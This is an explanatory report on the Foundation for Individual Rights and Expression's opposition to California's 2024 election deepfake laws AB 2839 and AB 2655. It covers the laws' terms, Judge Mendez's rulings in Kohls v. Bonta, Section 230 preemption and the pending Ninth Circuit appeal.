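# FIRE's opposition to California's 2024 election deepfake laws, AB 2839 and AB 2655

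## What did California's two laws require, and what part did FIRE play?

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2839 and AB 2655, two laws on deceptive digital media in elections, on 17 September 2024. AB 2839 let people sue those who knowingly distributed such media, and AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label it. The laws mainly targeted deepfakes, which are images, videos or audio clips made or altered with AI so that they seem to record something that never happened. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, called both laws unconstitutional. Federal judge John Mendez ruled against both in August 2025, and the dispute over AB 2655 then went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

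### The Harris video

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr. Reagan", posted "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" on X and YouTube. The video doctored the voice track of Harris's campaign ad so that she seems to call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it the same day, and his post drew more than 100 million views. On 28 July Newsom responded on X that manipulating a voice in an ad like this one "should be illegal". Kohls sued the state on the day Newsom signed the bills, in the case now known as *Kohls v. Bonta*. This account of the video comes from Kohls's filings, as Mendez summarized them in *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), an early ruling against AB 2839 in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California.

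Mendez wrote there that the Legislature passed the two bills after this incident. That is correct, but both bills were already under consideration before it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2839 (Pellerin)* (2024) analyzes the bill for a hearing on 2 July, more than three weeks before Kohls posted the video, and AB 2655 was on the agenda for the same day. The video could still have affected the final wording. The June version of AB 2839 limited "advertisement" to television, radio, telephone, text message or paper, and the enacted definition adds anything "distributed through the internet". The Legislature made that change some time after 24 June, but the reason isn't clear from the two versions alone.

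### AB 2839: lawsuits against people who share

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) added section 20012 to the state's Elections Code. It applies to any "person, committee, or other entity", which includes private individuals as well as campaigns. The law forbids them to share, knowingly and with malice, any ad or other message about an election that includes materially deceptive content about a candidate, an elected official, an elections official, or voting equipment and polling places. A fake of a candidate is covered only if it is reasonably likely to hurt a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and a fake of an elections official or a voting machine only if it is reasonably likely to "falsely undermine confidence" in the outcome of an election. For a fake of an elected official, either kind of harm is enough.

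"Materially deceptive content" is audio or visual media that someone has intentionally created or modified by digital means, so that a reasonable person would wrongly take it for an authentic record. It need not involve AI, but minor edits such as a change of brightness don't count. "Malice" here means that the distributor knew the content was false or acted with reckless disregard for the truth. It doesn't require ill will. Parodists know that the fakes they make are fake, so this requirement protects them very little. They have to rely on the reasonable-person test or on the label described below.

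California already had a narrower law, section 20010. It let candidates sue anyone who distributed a deceptive clip of them within 60 days of the election with intent to injure their reputation or deceive voters. AB 2839 doubled the period to 120 days and dropped the need to prove that intent. It also let any "recipient" sue, meaning anyone who sees or hears the clip. A recipient could ask a court to stop the distribution and award damages. The loser of a damages suit had to pay the winner's legal fees, which might deter frivolous suits but also increased the amount that someone who posted a clip could owe.

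Satire and parody were exempt only with a label. The label had to say that the image, audio or video "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". Its text had to be at least as large as the largest other text on screen and, in a video, remain visible throughout. Audio clips needed a spoken label at the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes if the clip was longer than that. The word "PARODY" in Kohls's title would not have been enough. Removing a required label, or knowingly reposting the content without it, was also a violation.

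AB 2839 let news organisations show deceptive content if they made clear that it was not a true record. It also imposed no liability on an "interactive computer service", the federal term that covers social networks and similar sites. The Legislature addressed those sites in AB 2655.

### AB 2655: duties for platforms

AB 2655, the California Legislature's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024*, covers websites and apps, such as social networks, video sites, advertising networks and search engines, that had at least one million California users in the preceding 12 months. Most of a platform's duties begin when someone reports content. The platform must give California residents an easy way to make a report, respond within 36 hours, and describe what it did or didn't do.

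If the reported post is a harmful fake of a candidate, an elections official or an elected official, and the platform knows this or recklessly disregards it, the platform must remove the post within 72 hours of the report. The California Legislature's *Elections Code section 20513* also requires the platform to find and remove identical or "substantially similar" copies of anything it has already removed.

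Within the same 72 hours, platforms must label other deceptive content as manipulated and not authentic. A fake clip of a candidate that appears five months before the election, too early for the removal rule, would need a label, as would a deceptive election message about voting machines.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2655 (Berman)* (2024), the stricter June version of the bill required platforms to block election deepfakes whenever they knew or should have known about them, even if nobody had reported them. The final version also exempts satire and parody without requiring a label, but platforms must still decide within three days whether a reported clip is satire.

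| | AB 2839 | AB 2655 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Any person, committee or other entity | Platforms with at least 1,000,000 California users |
| When it applies | 120 days before an election; for elections officials and voting equipment, until 60 days after | Removal: 120 days before, and for elections officials until 60 days after. Labels: from six months before, and for officials and the voting process until 60 days after |
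| Who can sue | Recipients, candidates, campaign committees, elections officials | Candidates, elected officials and elections officials who have first made a report; the Attorney General, district attorneys and city attorneys |
| What they can get | A court order, damages, legal fees | A court order |
| Standard of proof | Clear and convincing evidence | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Satire and parody | Exempt with the prescribed label | Exempt |

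AB 2839 took effect the day Newsom signed it because it was an urgency statute. AB 2655, an ordinary bill, did not take effect until after the November 2024 election.

### Why the sponsors wanted them

In the findings that open both laws, the Legislature declared that California was entering its first AI election and that voters would not know which images, audio or video they could trust. It said "bad actors" could now make fakes in a few clicks, such as a picture of a candidate taking a bribe or a video of an elections official saying that voting machines are not secure.

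Assemblymember Marc Berman, who wrote AB 2655, made the same case when Newsom signed it. He argued in his office's *Governor Newsom Signs Historic Legislation to Shield Elections from Deceptive Online Deepfakes* that practically anyone could now produce realistic fakes. His office added that deepfakes had already disrupted elections in Argentina, Slovakia, Taiwan and Bangladesh while platforms were cutting their trust and safety teams. A project of California Common Cause, a group that campaigns on voting and democracy, sponsored the bill. Its director, Jonathan Mehta Stein, blamed a hands-off approach to social media 20 years earlier for "dire, society-wide problems" and did not want to repeat that approach with AI.

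Common Cause also defended AB 2839, mostly by arguing that its scope was limited. It said the law would not cover obviously fake, jokey or cartoonish content, because no reasonable person would be deceived by it, and that only parody realistic enough to fool people would need a label. Whether the law's text supports this reading became one of the main points of dispute.

Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters got robocalls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary and to save their vote for November. This attempt to keep people from voting was the American example that came up repeatedly, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited it in support of both bills, though neither bill fits it well. AB 2655 deals with online platforms and would not have reached a phone call. AB 2839 does cover phone calls,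 but it doesn't specifically prohibit lying about when or where to vote. A plaintiff would have had to show that the call was likely to hurt a candidate's prospects, which is plausible when the voice is Biden's and the listeners are his voters. The Legislature's own example, a robocall in the Governor's voice announcing a false change of voting site, is harder to bring under the 2024 wording, because the Governor may not be on the ballot and the call doesn't obviously undermine confidence in the outcome of an election.

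The Legislature has since changed that wording. Newsom signed AB 502 on 19 September 2026, and the text in GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026) now refers to public confidence in an election's "process or outcome". Most of the other changes narrow the law. The period it covers before an election falls from 120 days to 30. Satire needs no label if a reasonable person would recognise it as satire, and a member of the public who only saw the clip can no longer sue, though the person it depicts can. The bill took effect immediately, in time for the November 2026 election. Newsom also extended the older deepfake law, section 20010, to 2031 on the same day, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new laws to protect California elections from Trump interference* (2026). FIRE's 2024 criticisms and Mendez's rulings concern AB 2839 before these amendments.

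### FIRE's part

FIRE is a US nonprofit that defends free speech through advocacy and litigation. Besides California's laws, it opposed a federal proposal to require AI disclosures in broadcast political ads and joined other groups in a letter against two AI bills in Congress. It views generative AI as a neutral tool of expression, like a pen, and believes the law should punish particular harms such as fraud and defamation, whatever tool the offender used.

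On the two California laws it took these steps:

- **September 2024, on AB 2839.** Aaron Terr, FIRE's director of public advocacy, said that the law threatened satire and parody and that people could break it by sharing a fake in order to criticise it. He compared the label to making a comedian announce every joke.
- **September 2024, on AB 2655.** In a second FIRE statement, Terr argued that platforms would face a flood of complaints, many of them frivolous, and would remove lawful speech to stay out of court. He added that the law violated the platforms' own right to choose what they host and conflicted with federal law.
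- **October 2024.** FIRE's *Deepfakes, democracy, and the perils of regulating new communications technologies*, an explainer last updated on 11 October, set these objections within a wider argument against state deepfake laws.
- **March 2026.** FIRE filed an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case, in the Ninth Circuit appeal over AB 2655, *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta*.

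In the second statement, Terr incorrectly wrote that AB 2839 "criminalizes" sharing deceptive content. Section 20012 allows civil suits but contains no criminal penalty.

Other groups opposed the bills before they passed. The Senate committee named the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Motion Picture Association among the opponents of AB 2839, and Oakland Privacy and TechNet among those of AB 2655. Neither summary names FIRE, but both list only examples of opponents, so they don't show whether FIRE lobbied legislators or asked Newsom for a veto.

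FIRE's objections and the court case rest on four legal ideas. The first is *strict scrutiny*, the test for laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and is using the least restrictive means of serving it. Mendez accepted that California has a compelling interest in fair elections, so the argument over AB 2839 was mostly about the means.

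A *facial challenge* is a claim that a law is invalid as written, not only as applied to one person. In free speech cases, a court works out everything the law covers and can strike it down if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. Kohls brought a facial challenge, which would protect everyone else too if it succeeded, as well as a challenge limited to his own videos.

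*Compelled speech* is speech that the government requires, such as the label AB 2839 required on parodies. Courts are suspicious of it even when the required words are true.

*Preemption* is the rule that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Section 230, the relevant federal law here, bars treating online services as the publisher or speaker of what their users post. A court that finds AB 2655 preempted can block it without deciding whether it violates the First Amendment.

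FIRE was not a party to the case and did not represent anyone in it. The arguments Mendez accepted or rejected came from Kohls and the other plaintiffs, even where FIRE had made the same ones in public.

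## Did AB 2839 threaten parody and satire, as FIRE argued?

AB 2839 threatened realistic parody. Anyone who imitated a candidate well enough to fool a reasonable viewer had to add a large label or risk a lawsuit, and Judge Mendez ruled against this requirement in 2024 and again in 2025. Obvious jokes were safer than FIRE suggested, and FIRE's short description of the law omitted several limits in the text.

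### FIRE's claims and the wording of the law

In its first statement, FIRE wrote that AB 2839 bans sharing deceptive, digitally modified content about candidates "for any purpose", so sharing a fake "even to criticize it" could break the law. The statement omits the law's malice requirement and its limits on timing and likely harm.

The malice requirement doesn't help the critic in FIRE's example, because it depended on knowledge, and someone who posts a fake to expose it knows that it is fake. The critic would have to argue instead that a clip with "FAKE" written across it no longer looks authentic, or that a debunking post is unlikely to hurt the candidate. These arguments are good when the warning is in the clip itself, but weaker when it is only in the text of the post, which the next person to share the clip may leave out. The exemption for news reporting covered broadcasters, newspapers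 and magazines, but not an ordinary account on X. So FIRE was right that a good purpose was no defence in itself. Mendez didn't decide the critic's case in either ruling.

FIRE's statement on AB 2655 mistakenly used the word "criminalizes". The mistake matters because judges tolerate more vagueness in a law that has only civil remedies, and California relied on this.

FIRE also wrote that the law "requires satire and parody to be labeled", but the requirement applied only to parody that a reasonable person would take for real. Minnesota, where spreading certain election deepfakes is a crime, has a similar limit in its law, and FIRE's explainer doubted that it would stop enforcement against parodies. Its example was the Harris video, in which the fake Harris says that she doesn't "know the first thing about running the country". FIRE thought this line should make clear that the video was a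 joke, yet Newsom and Senator Amy Klobuchar were among those who criticised it as misleading.

Two politicians' reactions are weak evidence of how a court would apply the test, but better evidence that a parodist could expect to be sued, since AB 2839 let candidates bring cases themselves. The comparison with Minnesota is imperfect because that state's law has no exemption for satire.

### California's reply

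The state answered that AB 2839 mostly didn't apply to parody, because parody does not pass for an authentic record. The California Attorney General's *Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024) gave examples that no reasonable person would believe: Trump's or Harris's face on Superman's body, or either of them crossing the Delaware in George Washington's place or taking the first step on the moon. The California Attorney General's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) added *Saturday Night Live* sketches and the satirical site The Onion. It also applied a rule from defamation law, under which a court asks whether a hypothetical reasonable reader could be misled, not whether some actual readers were.

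On this view the label gave parodists extra protection, because anyone unsure whether a video was too realistic could add it and be safe. The state argued that the label would not spoil the joke, since a parody usually works only if the audience recognises it as parody.

That is a fair reply to FIRE's comparison with a comedian who has to announce every joke, although an audience may enjoy working out the joke. But the state's examples are easy ones, since nobody would believe, for instance, that Harris crossed the Delaware during the Revolutionary War. Kohls's video is a harder case because it imitated a campaign ad, in which candidates really do speak, and used a copy of Harris's voice.

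### The Harris video under the statute

Applying AB 2839 to his video takes several steps.

1. **Timing.** Kohls posted it 102 days before the election, within the 120-day period but before the law existed. AB 2839 could apply only to sharing after 17 September.
2. **Type of message.** It was a public communication about a candidate, which was enough.
3. **Alteration.** Kohls acknowledged significant digital editing. The video mixes real recordings of Harris with invented lines, including one about serving under "the ultimate deep state puppet".
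4. **Harm.** A candidate who appears to boast of hiding her incompetence will probably lose some respect, though Mendez later found the law's test for harm too vague.
5. **Malice.** Kohls knew that the lines were fake. For people who reposted the video, the answer depends on what they knew or recklessly ignored.
6. **Authenticity.** The video counted as materially deceptive only if it would appear to a reasonable person to be a real record.
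7. **Label.** The prescribed notice was not on screen. If a reasonable person would have taken the video for real, sharing it without the notice was illegal. If not, it needed no notice.

The result therefore depended on authenticity, and the state's position on that was inconsistent. In September 2024 the California Attorney General pointed out that Musk's post never mentioned parody, and wrote that a voter who saw the video there could have concluded "that it was real". When the Attorney General repeated the argument in March 2025, he left out those words and wrote only that such a voter would have had "no express notice" of the parody. At the hearing on 5 August 2025, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the video.

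The state had reason to be cautious. If the video could fool voters, a label looked useful, but AB 2839 then plainly covered political parody. If it couldn't, parody was safe, but the state lost its best example of why a label was needed.

### The October 2024 injunction

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked almost all of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, 15 days after Newsom signed it. At that stage Kohls only had to show that he would probably win, and Judge Mendez thought he would, both on his facial challenge and on his claim that the required label was compelled speech.

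AB 2839 was a content-based law, subject to strict scrutiny, because it singled out speech about elections and permitted or prohibited it according to whether it was true. It probably failed that test because the state had less restrictive options in counterspeech and existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright. Mendez also thought the law was far too broad. It required only a reasonable likelihood of harm, and almost any altered clip might seem harmful to somebody. One of his examples was an AI-generated estimate of voter turnout, which someone might say undermined confidence in the result. That example is a poor one, because AB 2839 covered fakes of particular people and of voting equipment or property, not turnout figures alone.

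The label's size was a more concrete problem. The notice for a video is eleven words long, and it must be at least as large as the biggest other text in the video and stay on screen throughout. Kohls said that this would cover the whole frame of his video and make it almost unwatchable, and Mendez agreed. California had asked for a more lenient test than strict scrutiny, like the one courts apply to campaign finance disclosure rules. Mendez replied that the label would fail that test too, because it drowned out the parodist's own message.

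Mendez left one provision in force, the rule on spoken notices in audio-only clips. Neither side had specifically raised it, but he found it reasonable on its face. The rule seems unlikely to have any effect by itself, because the notice was a condition for an exemption from prohibitions he had just blocked.

### The August 2025 judgment

By 2025 two more plaintiffs had joined: The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California political blogger. On 29 August, Mendez ruled for all three without a trial in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), which went further than his first ruling.

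Mendez wrote that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint as well as by topic. It punished fakes that could harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, but not fakes that flattered a candidate or increased confidence. It also discriminated by speaker, because it set looser rules for broadcasters, websites and candidates who made fakes of themselves than for the plaintiffs. Mendez described the plaintiffs as "categorically barred", which is too strong, since parodists could also post if they used the label.

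One objection to the viewpoint argument is that defamation law is also one-sided, since it gives people a remedy for damaging falsehoods but not for flattering ones. The strength of this objection depends largely on how closely AB 2839 resembled defamation law.

**Defamation and fraud.** California argued that AB 2839 restricted lies that a state can punish. Under *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about a man who lied about receiving the Medal of Honor, a lie does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false, but a state can punish lies that cause a legally recognised harm or bring the liar a material gain. The California Attorney General argued that damage to a reputation is such a harm, and that votes a candidate wins with a deepfake are a material gain.

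Mendez found the law broader than these categories. AB 2839 punished speech that might hurt someone's "electoral prospects", which defamation law does not do. Fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie and was injured, and AB 2839 required neither. He conceded that some fakes covered by the law would be defamatory or fraudulent, and that the state could punish those.

Mendez thought the biggest difference between AB 2839 and defamation law was that AB 2839 let any viewer sue, even over a repost, while defamation law generally leaves the lawsuit to the person harmed. He wrote that this let almost anyone act as "a censorship czar". The state had argued in 2024 that plaintiffs would still need legal standing and clear and convincing evidence. Those requirements might defeat a bad case, but the parodist would still have to defend against it.

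Mendez also rejected the state's claim that the law generally did not restrict parody. He wrote that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones, and that the state had said in 2024 that a voter could have believed the Harris video. FIRE had raised the same concern, though Mendez was responding to the plaintiffs.

The judge's reasoning on this point is weaker than his conclusion suggests. He wrote that content need only "falsely appear . . . authentic" in some respect to break the law. The words he left out include "to a reasonable person", and the state's whole defence of parody depended on them. He had quoted the full definition earlier in the judgment, but he never explained why a reasonable person would believe these particular videos. The fact that some viewers were fooled doesn't show that a reasonable person would be.

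Judge John Mendez's reasoning was stronger on AB 2839's labeling requirement for parody and satire. He applied strict scrutiny because the requirement covered creative work rather than campaign finance. He also cited a Ninth Circuit ruling against a warning that would have filled only 20% of an advertisement. A mandatory disclaimer, he wrote, "would kill the joke". Even parodists who thought a video was obviously parody might add the label to be safe, so a provision the state offered as extra protection also pressures them to label their work.

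Mendez had left the vagueness claim undecided in 2024. Now he found that nobody could reliably tell what was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's prospects. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders, for example, might please the candidate's supporters but put off other voters. California replied that the law was clear in most cases, required malice, and carried only civil remedies. But the state's lawyer had declined to say whether the law covered the video that started the case, so Kohls could hardly be expected to know.

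### Could part of the law have survived?

Even if AB 2839 was unconstitutional when applied to parodists, it might have been valid against other fakes. Several outside groups urged Mendez to consider this before he struck down the whole law.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, raised the issue before the first ruling. Its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supported neither side and took no position on whether AB 2839 should stand. The group wanted a proper facial analysis that would not needlessly cut short other legislatures' work, and noted that 18 other states had similar laws. Kohls opposed the filing as too late. Five days later, Mendez set out the correct test but weighed valid against invalid uses in little more than a sentence.

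The Campaign Legal Center (2025), which works on campaign finance and had supported versions of the bill, admitted that parts of the law "may benefit from further refinement". But it argued that the law had a legitimate core, because a ban on fraudulent campaign ads also protects voters' interest in reliable information. By then, more than 20 states had passed laws on deceptive election media. The organization saw no justification for "sweeping facial invalidation".

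The *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* made the most detailed case. EPIC, a privacy and civil liberties group, took no view on whether the plaintiffs should win for their own videos. It argued that nobody had ever enforced AB 2839, so striking down the whole law meant guessing about uses the plaintiffs hadn't discussed. A fake elections official who gives voters the wrong date, for instance, resembles the impersonation of a government officer, which the state may punish. Using a rival's face to win office resembles the misappropriation of a person's likeness. EPIC also doubted that counterspeech always works. The government can publish a list of medal winners to expose someone who lies about receiving one, as the defendant in *Alvarez* did, but it can't keep a record of everything every candidate has said.

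EPIC wanted the court to strike down only the invalid parts of AB 2839, if it found any. The law had separate prohibitions for candidates, elections officials, elected officials and voting equipment, and each could work without the others. It also had a severability clause, which meant that if a court struck down one provision, any others that could work without it would remain in effect.

Mendez addressed EPIC's comparisons in one sentence, writing that the group "ultimately concedes" that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly". This overstated the concession. EPIC had said that the law was broader than misappropriation "in some ways", such as who may sue, but that its applications served the same purpose. EPIC had not made the same concession about impersonation.

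The judge mainly answered that a law that discriminates by viewpoint on its face does so every time anyone applies it, so otherwise valid uses can't save it. He relied on *Iancu v. Brunetti*, a 2019 Supreme Court decision on trademarks. He added that the invalid uses would regularly outweigh the valid ones anyway, but he didn't go through them as EPIC had asked. If a higher court disagreed about viewpoint discrimination, a court would still need to do that.

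The vagueness ruling is a better answer to EPIC, although Mendez didn't present it as one. All four prohibitions depended on either likely harm to a candidate or a likely loss of confidence in the outcome. He found both standards too vague, so removing one prohibition would not fix the problem in the others.

Mendez also refused to uphold the labeling requirement, though California offered to drop the rule on text size so that the notice would no longer fill the screen. He replied that the remaining rule would single out satire and parody, while fakes seriously meant to deceive would need no label. This reasoning works only because he had already rejected the ban on those fakes. He also struck down the spoken notice requirement, which he had left in place in 2024. It was in the part of the law about candidates who make deepfakes of themselves, so he now treated it as another rule for particular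 speakers.

### Whom the injunction protects

The 2024 order stopped Attorney General Rob Bonta and Secretary of State Shirley Weber from enforcing any of AB 2839 except the audio rule, and its wording did not limit protection to Kohls. The permanent injunction covers the whole law but protects only the named plaintiffs: Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. Mendez gave no reason for the change. Other parodists can cite his reasoning if someone sues them, but other judges don't have to follow it.

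The injunction may not fully protect even the three plaintiffs. It binds Bonta, Weber and people acting with them, but AB 2839 also let candidates and ordinary viewers sue. No candidate or viewer was a defendant, so it isn't clear that the injunction would stop one from suing Kohls. The law stayed in the Elections Code, and the Legislature amended it in 2026.

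## Could California make platforms take deepfakes down?

When Newsom signed AB 2655 in September 2024, FIRE predicted that platforms would "err on the side of caution" and remove huge amounts of lawful speech to stay out of court. Judge Mendez ruled against the law in August 2025 because Section 230 doesn't let a state impose this kind of duty on platforms. He didn't decide whether FIRE's prediction was right. California has appealed.

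### Why platforms might remove too much

Suppose that three weeks before an election someone uploads a clip in which a candidate seems to insult her own voters, and her campaign reports it as a deepfake. The campaign loses almost nothing by reporting it, even if the clip is real. The platform's staff then have 72 hours to decide whether someone altered the clip, whether a reasonable viewer would think it is real, whether it is satire, and whether it is likely to hurt her chances. They may have no original recording to compare it with.

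Under AB 2655, a platform risks more by keeping a clip it should have removed than by removing a lawful one. The candidate or a public prosecutor can take it to court for keeping the clip, but the law gives a person whose lawful clip is removed no right to sue, and the platform loses only one post out of millions. A wrong removal can also lead to others, because the platform must then look for "substantially similar" copies and remove those too. If complaints came in the numbers FIRE expected, platforms would face this choice repeatedly.

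The law's knowledge requirement, high standard of proof and lack of damages weaken the incentive. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the law, points out that courts can punish disobedience as contempt, but that comes only after a platform has lost and ignored a court order. Still, defending even a winning case costs more than deleting a post, and a platform that has received a detailed report can't easily claim that it knew nothing.

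FIRE cited the copyright system as evidence, in which platforms take material down after the owner sends a notice. It wrote that platforms make "inaccurate judgments" under that system but gave no figures. The plaintiffs later filed work by several scholars of copyright takedowns, including Jennifer Urban and Wendy Seltzer, according to the docket in Pollard (2025), *Kohls v. Bonta*. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, has given the same warning about takedown systems in the appeal.

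The comparison with copyright gives good reason to expect some wrongful removals, but it is a poor guide to their number. Copyright owners can claim damages, so platforms probably face more pressure to remove content under copyright law. It is usually easier, though, to tell whether a clip copies a film than whether a reasonable voter would believe it. Nobody has seen how platforms would behave under AB 2655, because the state never enforced it. From November 2024 the state agreed to a series of pauses in enforcement, the last until 25 October 2025, and Mendez ruled before that pause ended.

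### How Section 230 works

A newspaper that prints a reader's libellous letter can be liable for it, and so can the reader who wrote it. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, changes this for online services. If someone posts a libel on YouTube, the victim can sue that person but can't sue YouTube as the publisher.

The main clause, section 230(c)(1), protects a company when it provides an online service, somebody else supplied the content, and the legal claim treats the company as the publisher or speaker of that content. Section 230(e)(3) bars any state-law claim inconsistent with this protection. Because the bar applies to the claim itself, it makes no difference that AB 2655 offers a court order rather than damages.

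X and Rumble, a video platform, clearly provide online services, and their users supply the posts. The dispute is over whether AB 2655 treats them as publishers. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), the Ninth Circuit described publishing as reviewing, editing, and deciding whether to publish or withdraw content. A woman had sued Yahoo for failing to remove fake profiles of her that her former boyfriend had posted. Section 230 barred her claim that Yahoo was negligent in leaving them up. It didn't bar her separate claim that Yahoo had broken a promise to remove them, because that duty came from the promise.

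AB 2655's removal rule looks much more like the negligence claim. A platform breaks the rule by leaving up a user's post, and can comply only by reviewing the post and taking it down. The rule doesn't rest on a promise or any other separate duty.

Section 230 doesn't protect the person who made the deepfake, and platforms can still remove deepfakes under their own rules. Rumble removes posts that promote racism or violence but chooses not to police its users' political speech, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026). AB 2655 would have taken away Rumble's choice about whether to police that speech.

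### The August 2025 ruling and the state's promise

Mendez heard both sides on 5 August 2025 and ruled against AB 2655 from the bench, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported the next day. He gave his reasons aloud and told the plaintiffs' lawyers to draft an order for the state's lawyer to approve. The resulting *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) is three pages long and states conclusions with hardly any reasoning.

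That judgment, dated 20 August, declares that Section 230 preempts AB 2655. It permanently bars the Attorney General and the Secretary of State from enforcing any part of the law against X and Rumble. It protects only those two companies, although Mendez also wrote that applying the law to any other online service would violate Section 230.

Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert needed broader relief than an injunction for X and Rumble, because they post on platforms that other people run. Under such an injunction, the state could still make YouTube take down Kohls's videos. After talks that Mendez had ordered, the state agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service. The *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), which Mendez signed for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California on 28 August, names Facebook, Instagram and YouTube as examples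 of such services.

Because of the judgment and the agreement, Mendez did not decide whether AB 2655 violates the First Amendment or California's constitution, or whether it was too vague. Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta*, a case page by the satirical site's lawyers, states that a court found both laws unconstitutional on 29 August, but the free speech ruling that day concerned only AB 2839. FIRE had argued against AB 2655 on both free speech and federal law grounds in 2024, and the plaintiffs won on the federal law argument.

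The state's promise ends automatically if an appeals court vacates the judgment. Like the AB 2839 injunction, the promise doesn't bind candidates, so a platform sued by one would have to raise Section 230 as a defence.

### California's appeal

California appealed on 19 September 2025, in *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta*, No. 25-6138. The state filed its opening brief on 12 January 2026 and the plaintiffs answered on 11 March, according to the timeline in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. X filed a separate answer that day, according to its law firm, Cahill (2026). The timeline lists no oral argument or decision, and the Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

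The issues in the appeal concern only AB 2655. California seems to have left the AB 2839 judgment alone and amended that law instead.

California argues in its opening brief that Section 230 doesn't stop states from requiring platforms to remove certain material, MediaPost's *California To Court* reported. X replied that the law forces platforms to adopt a "government-imposed system" for regulating political content, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*.

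FIRE and TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, answered the state point by point in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom*, filed on 18 March 2026. Their brief quotes only short passages from the state's brief, and an opponent's selection may not show an argument at its best, but the passages make the state's main arguments clear.

California argues that Mendez used a "but-for" test, blocking the law merely because no platform would be liable but for a user's post. The Ninth Circuit rejected that test in *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016). A woman had sued a networking site for models because it did not warn her about two men who used it to find victims. The site could have warned her without changing or removing anyone's post, so Section 230 did not bar her claim. FIRE and TechFreedom reply that AB 2655 is different because it orders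 platforms to review and remove posts. They are right about the removal rule, since a platform can obey it only by removing a user's post.

They barely discuss the labels and the reporting system, where California has a better case. A platform can set up a complaints form without removing anything. In *Doe v. Twitter* (2025), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim that Twitter had made child sexual abuse material too hard to report, but rejected claims over its failure to remove the material. Mendez's judgment also cites section 230(c)(2)(B), which protects services that provide tools for blocking content, and Alliance Defending Freedom uses that clause against the reporting requirement. The clause fits poorly because AB 2655 would penalise a platform for failing to provide a tool.

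The state also relies on the common-law distinction between publishers and distributors. A bookshop is a distributor, liable for a libel in a book it sells only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel. AB 2655 is similar because a platform's duty to remove content depends on what the platform knows. California says the law "is indifferent as to whether a platform is a common-law publisher or distributor", so a platform's liability doesn't come from being a publisher.

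FIRE and TechFreedom respond by citing *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), in which the Fourth Circuit held that "publisher" in Section 230 includes distributors. The court reasoned that if a complaint were enough to make a service liable, the service would have an incentive to delete whatever people complained about, much like what FIRE predicted about AB 2655. The Ninth Circuit wrote in *Batzel v. Smith* (2003) that Section 230 also overrides the traditional treatment of distributors.

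Some influential people reject that reading. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in 2020 that Section 230 may leave distributors liable, and Senator Josh Hawley (2026) argued in a Supreme Court brief in *Doe v. Twitter* that Congress meant to keep the distinction. But a Ninth Circuit panel normally must follow the circuit's earlier decisions, so this argument probably has a better chance in the Supreme Court.

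### A platform with no choice

According to FIRE and TechFreedom, California argues that AB 2655 doesn't treat platforms as publishers. Its reasoning is that publishers decide what to publish, and a platform has no choice when the law requires it to remove a deepfake.

FIRE and TechFreedom call this "chutzpah". They argue that a state can't abolish an editorial choice and then deny that it has regulated one, and that it makes no difference whether the duty to remove comes from a statute or from ordinary tort law. Their argument is convincing because, if the state were right, any law could avoid Section 230 by making removal compulsory, and the protection would be weakest against the strictest laws. AB 2655 may not even leave platforms without a choice, since they must judge what is satire and what a reasonable person would believe.

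They also say that California, by admitting that it takes away editorial discretion, "effectively admits to violating the First Amendment". That doesn't follow, because California can reply that platforms have no constitutional right to host fraudulent or defamatory fakes. One question Mendez left undecided is how much of AB 2655 covers such speech.

### The bookshop comparison

A state can punish a bookshop for knowingly selling child sexual abuse material. California says AB 2655 similarly bans the "knowing distribution of harmful or illicit materials", and that nothing suggests Congress meant to give online platforms "a special exemption" that physical shops lack.

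In one of their two replies, FIRE and TechFreedom argue that the First Amendment protects most political deepfakes but not child sexual abuse material. This distinction matters for the free speech claims but does little to settle what Section 230 means, because Section 230 also covers unlawful posts.

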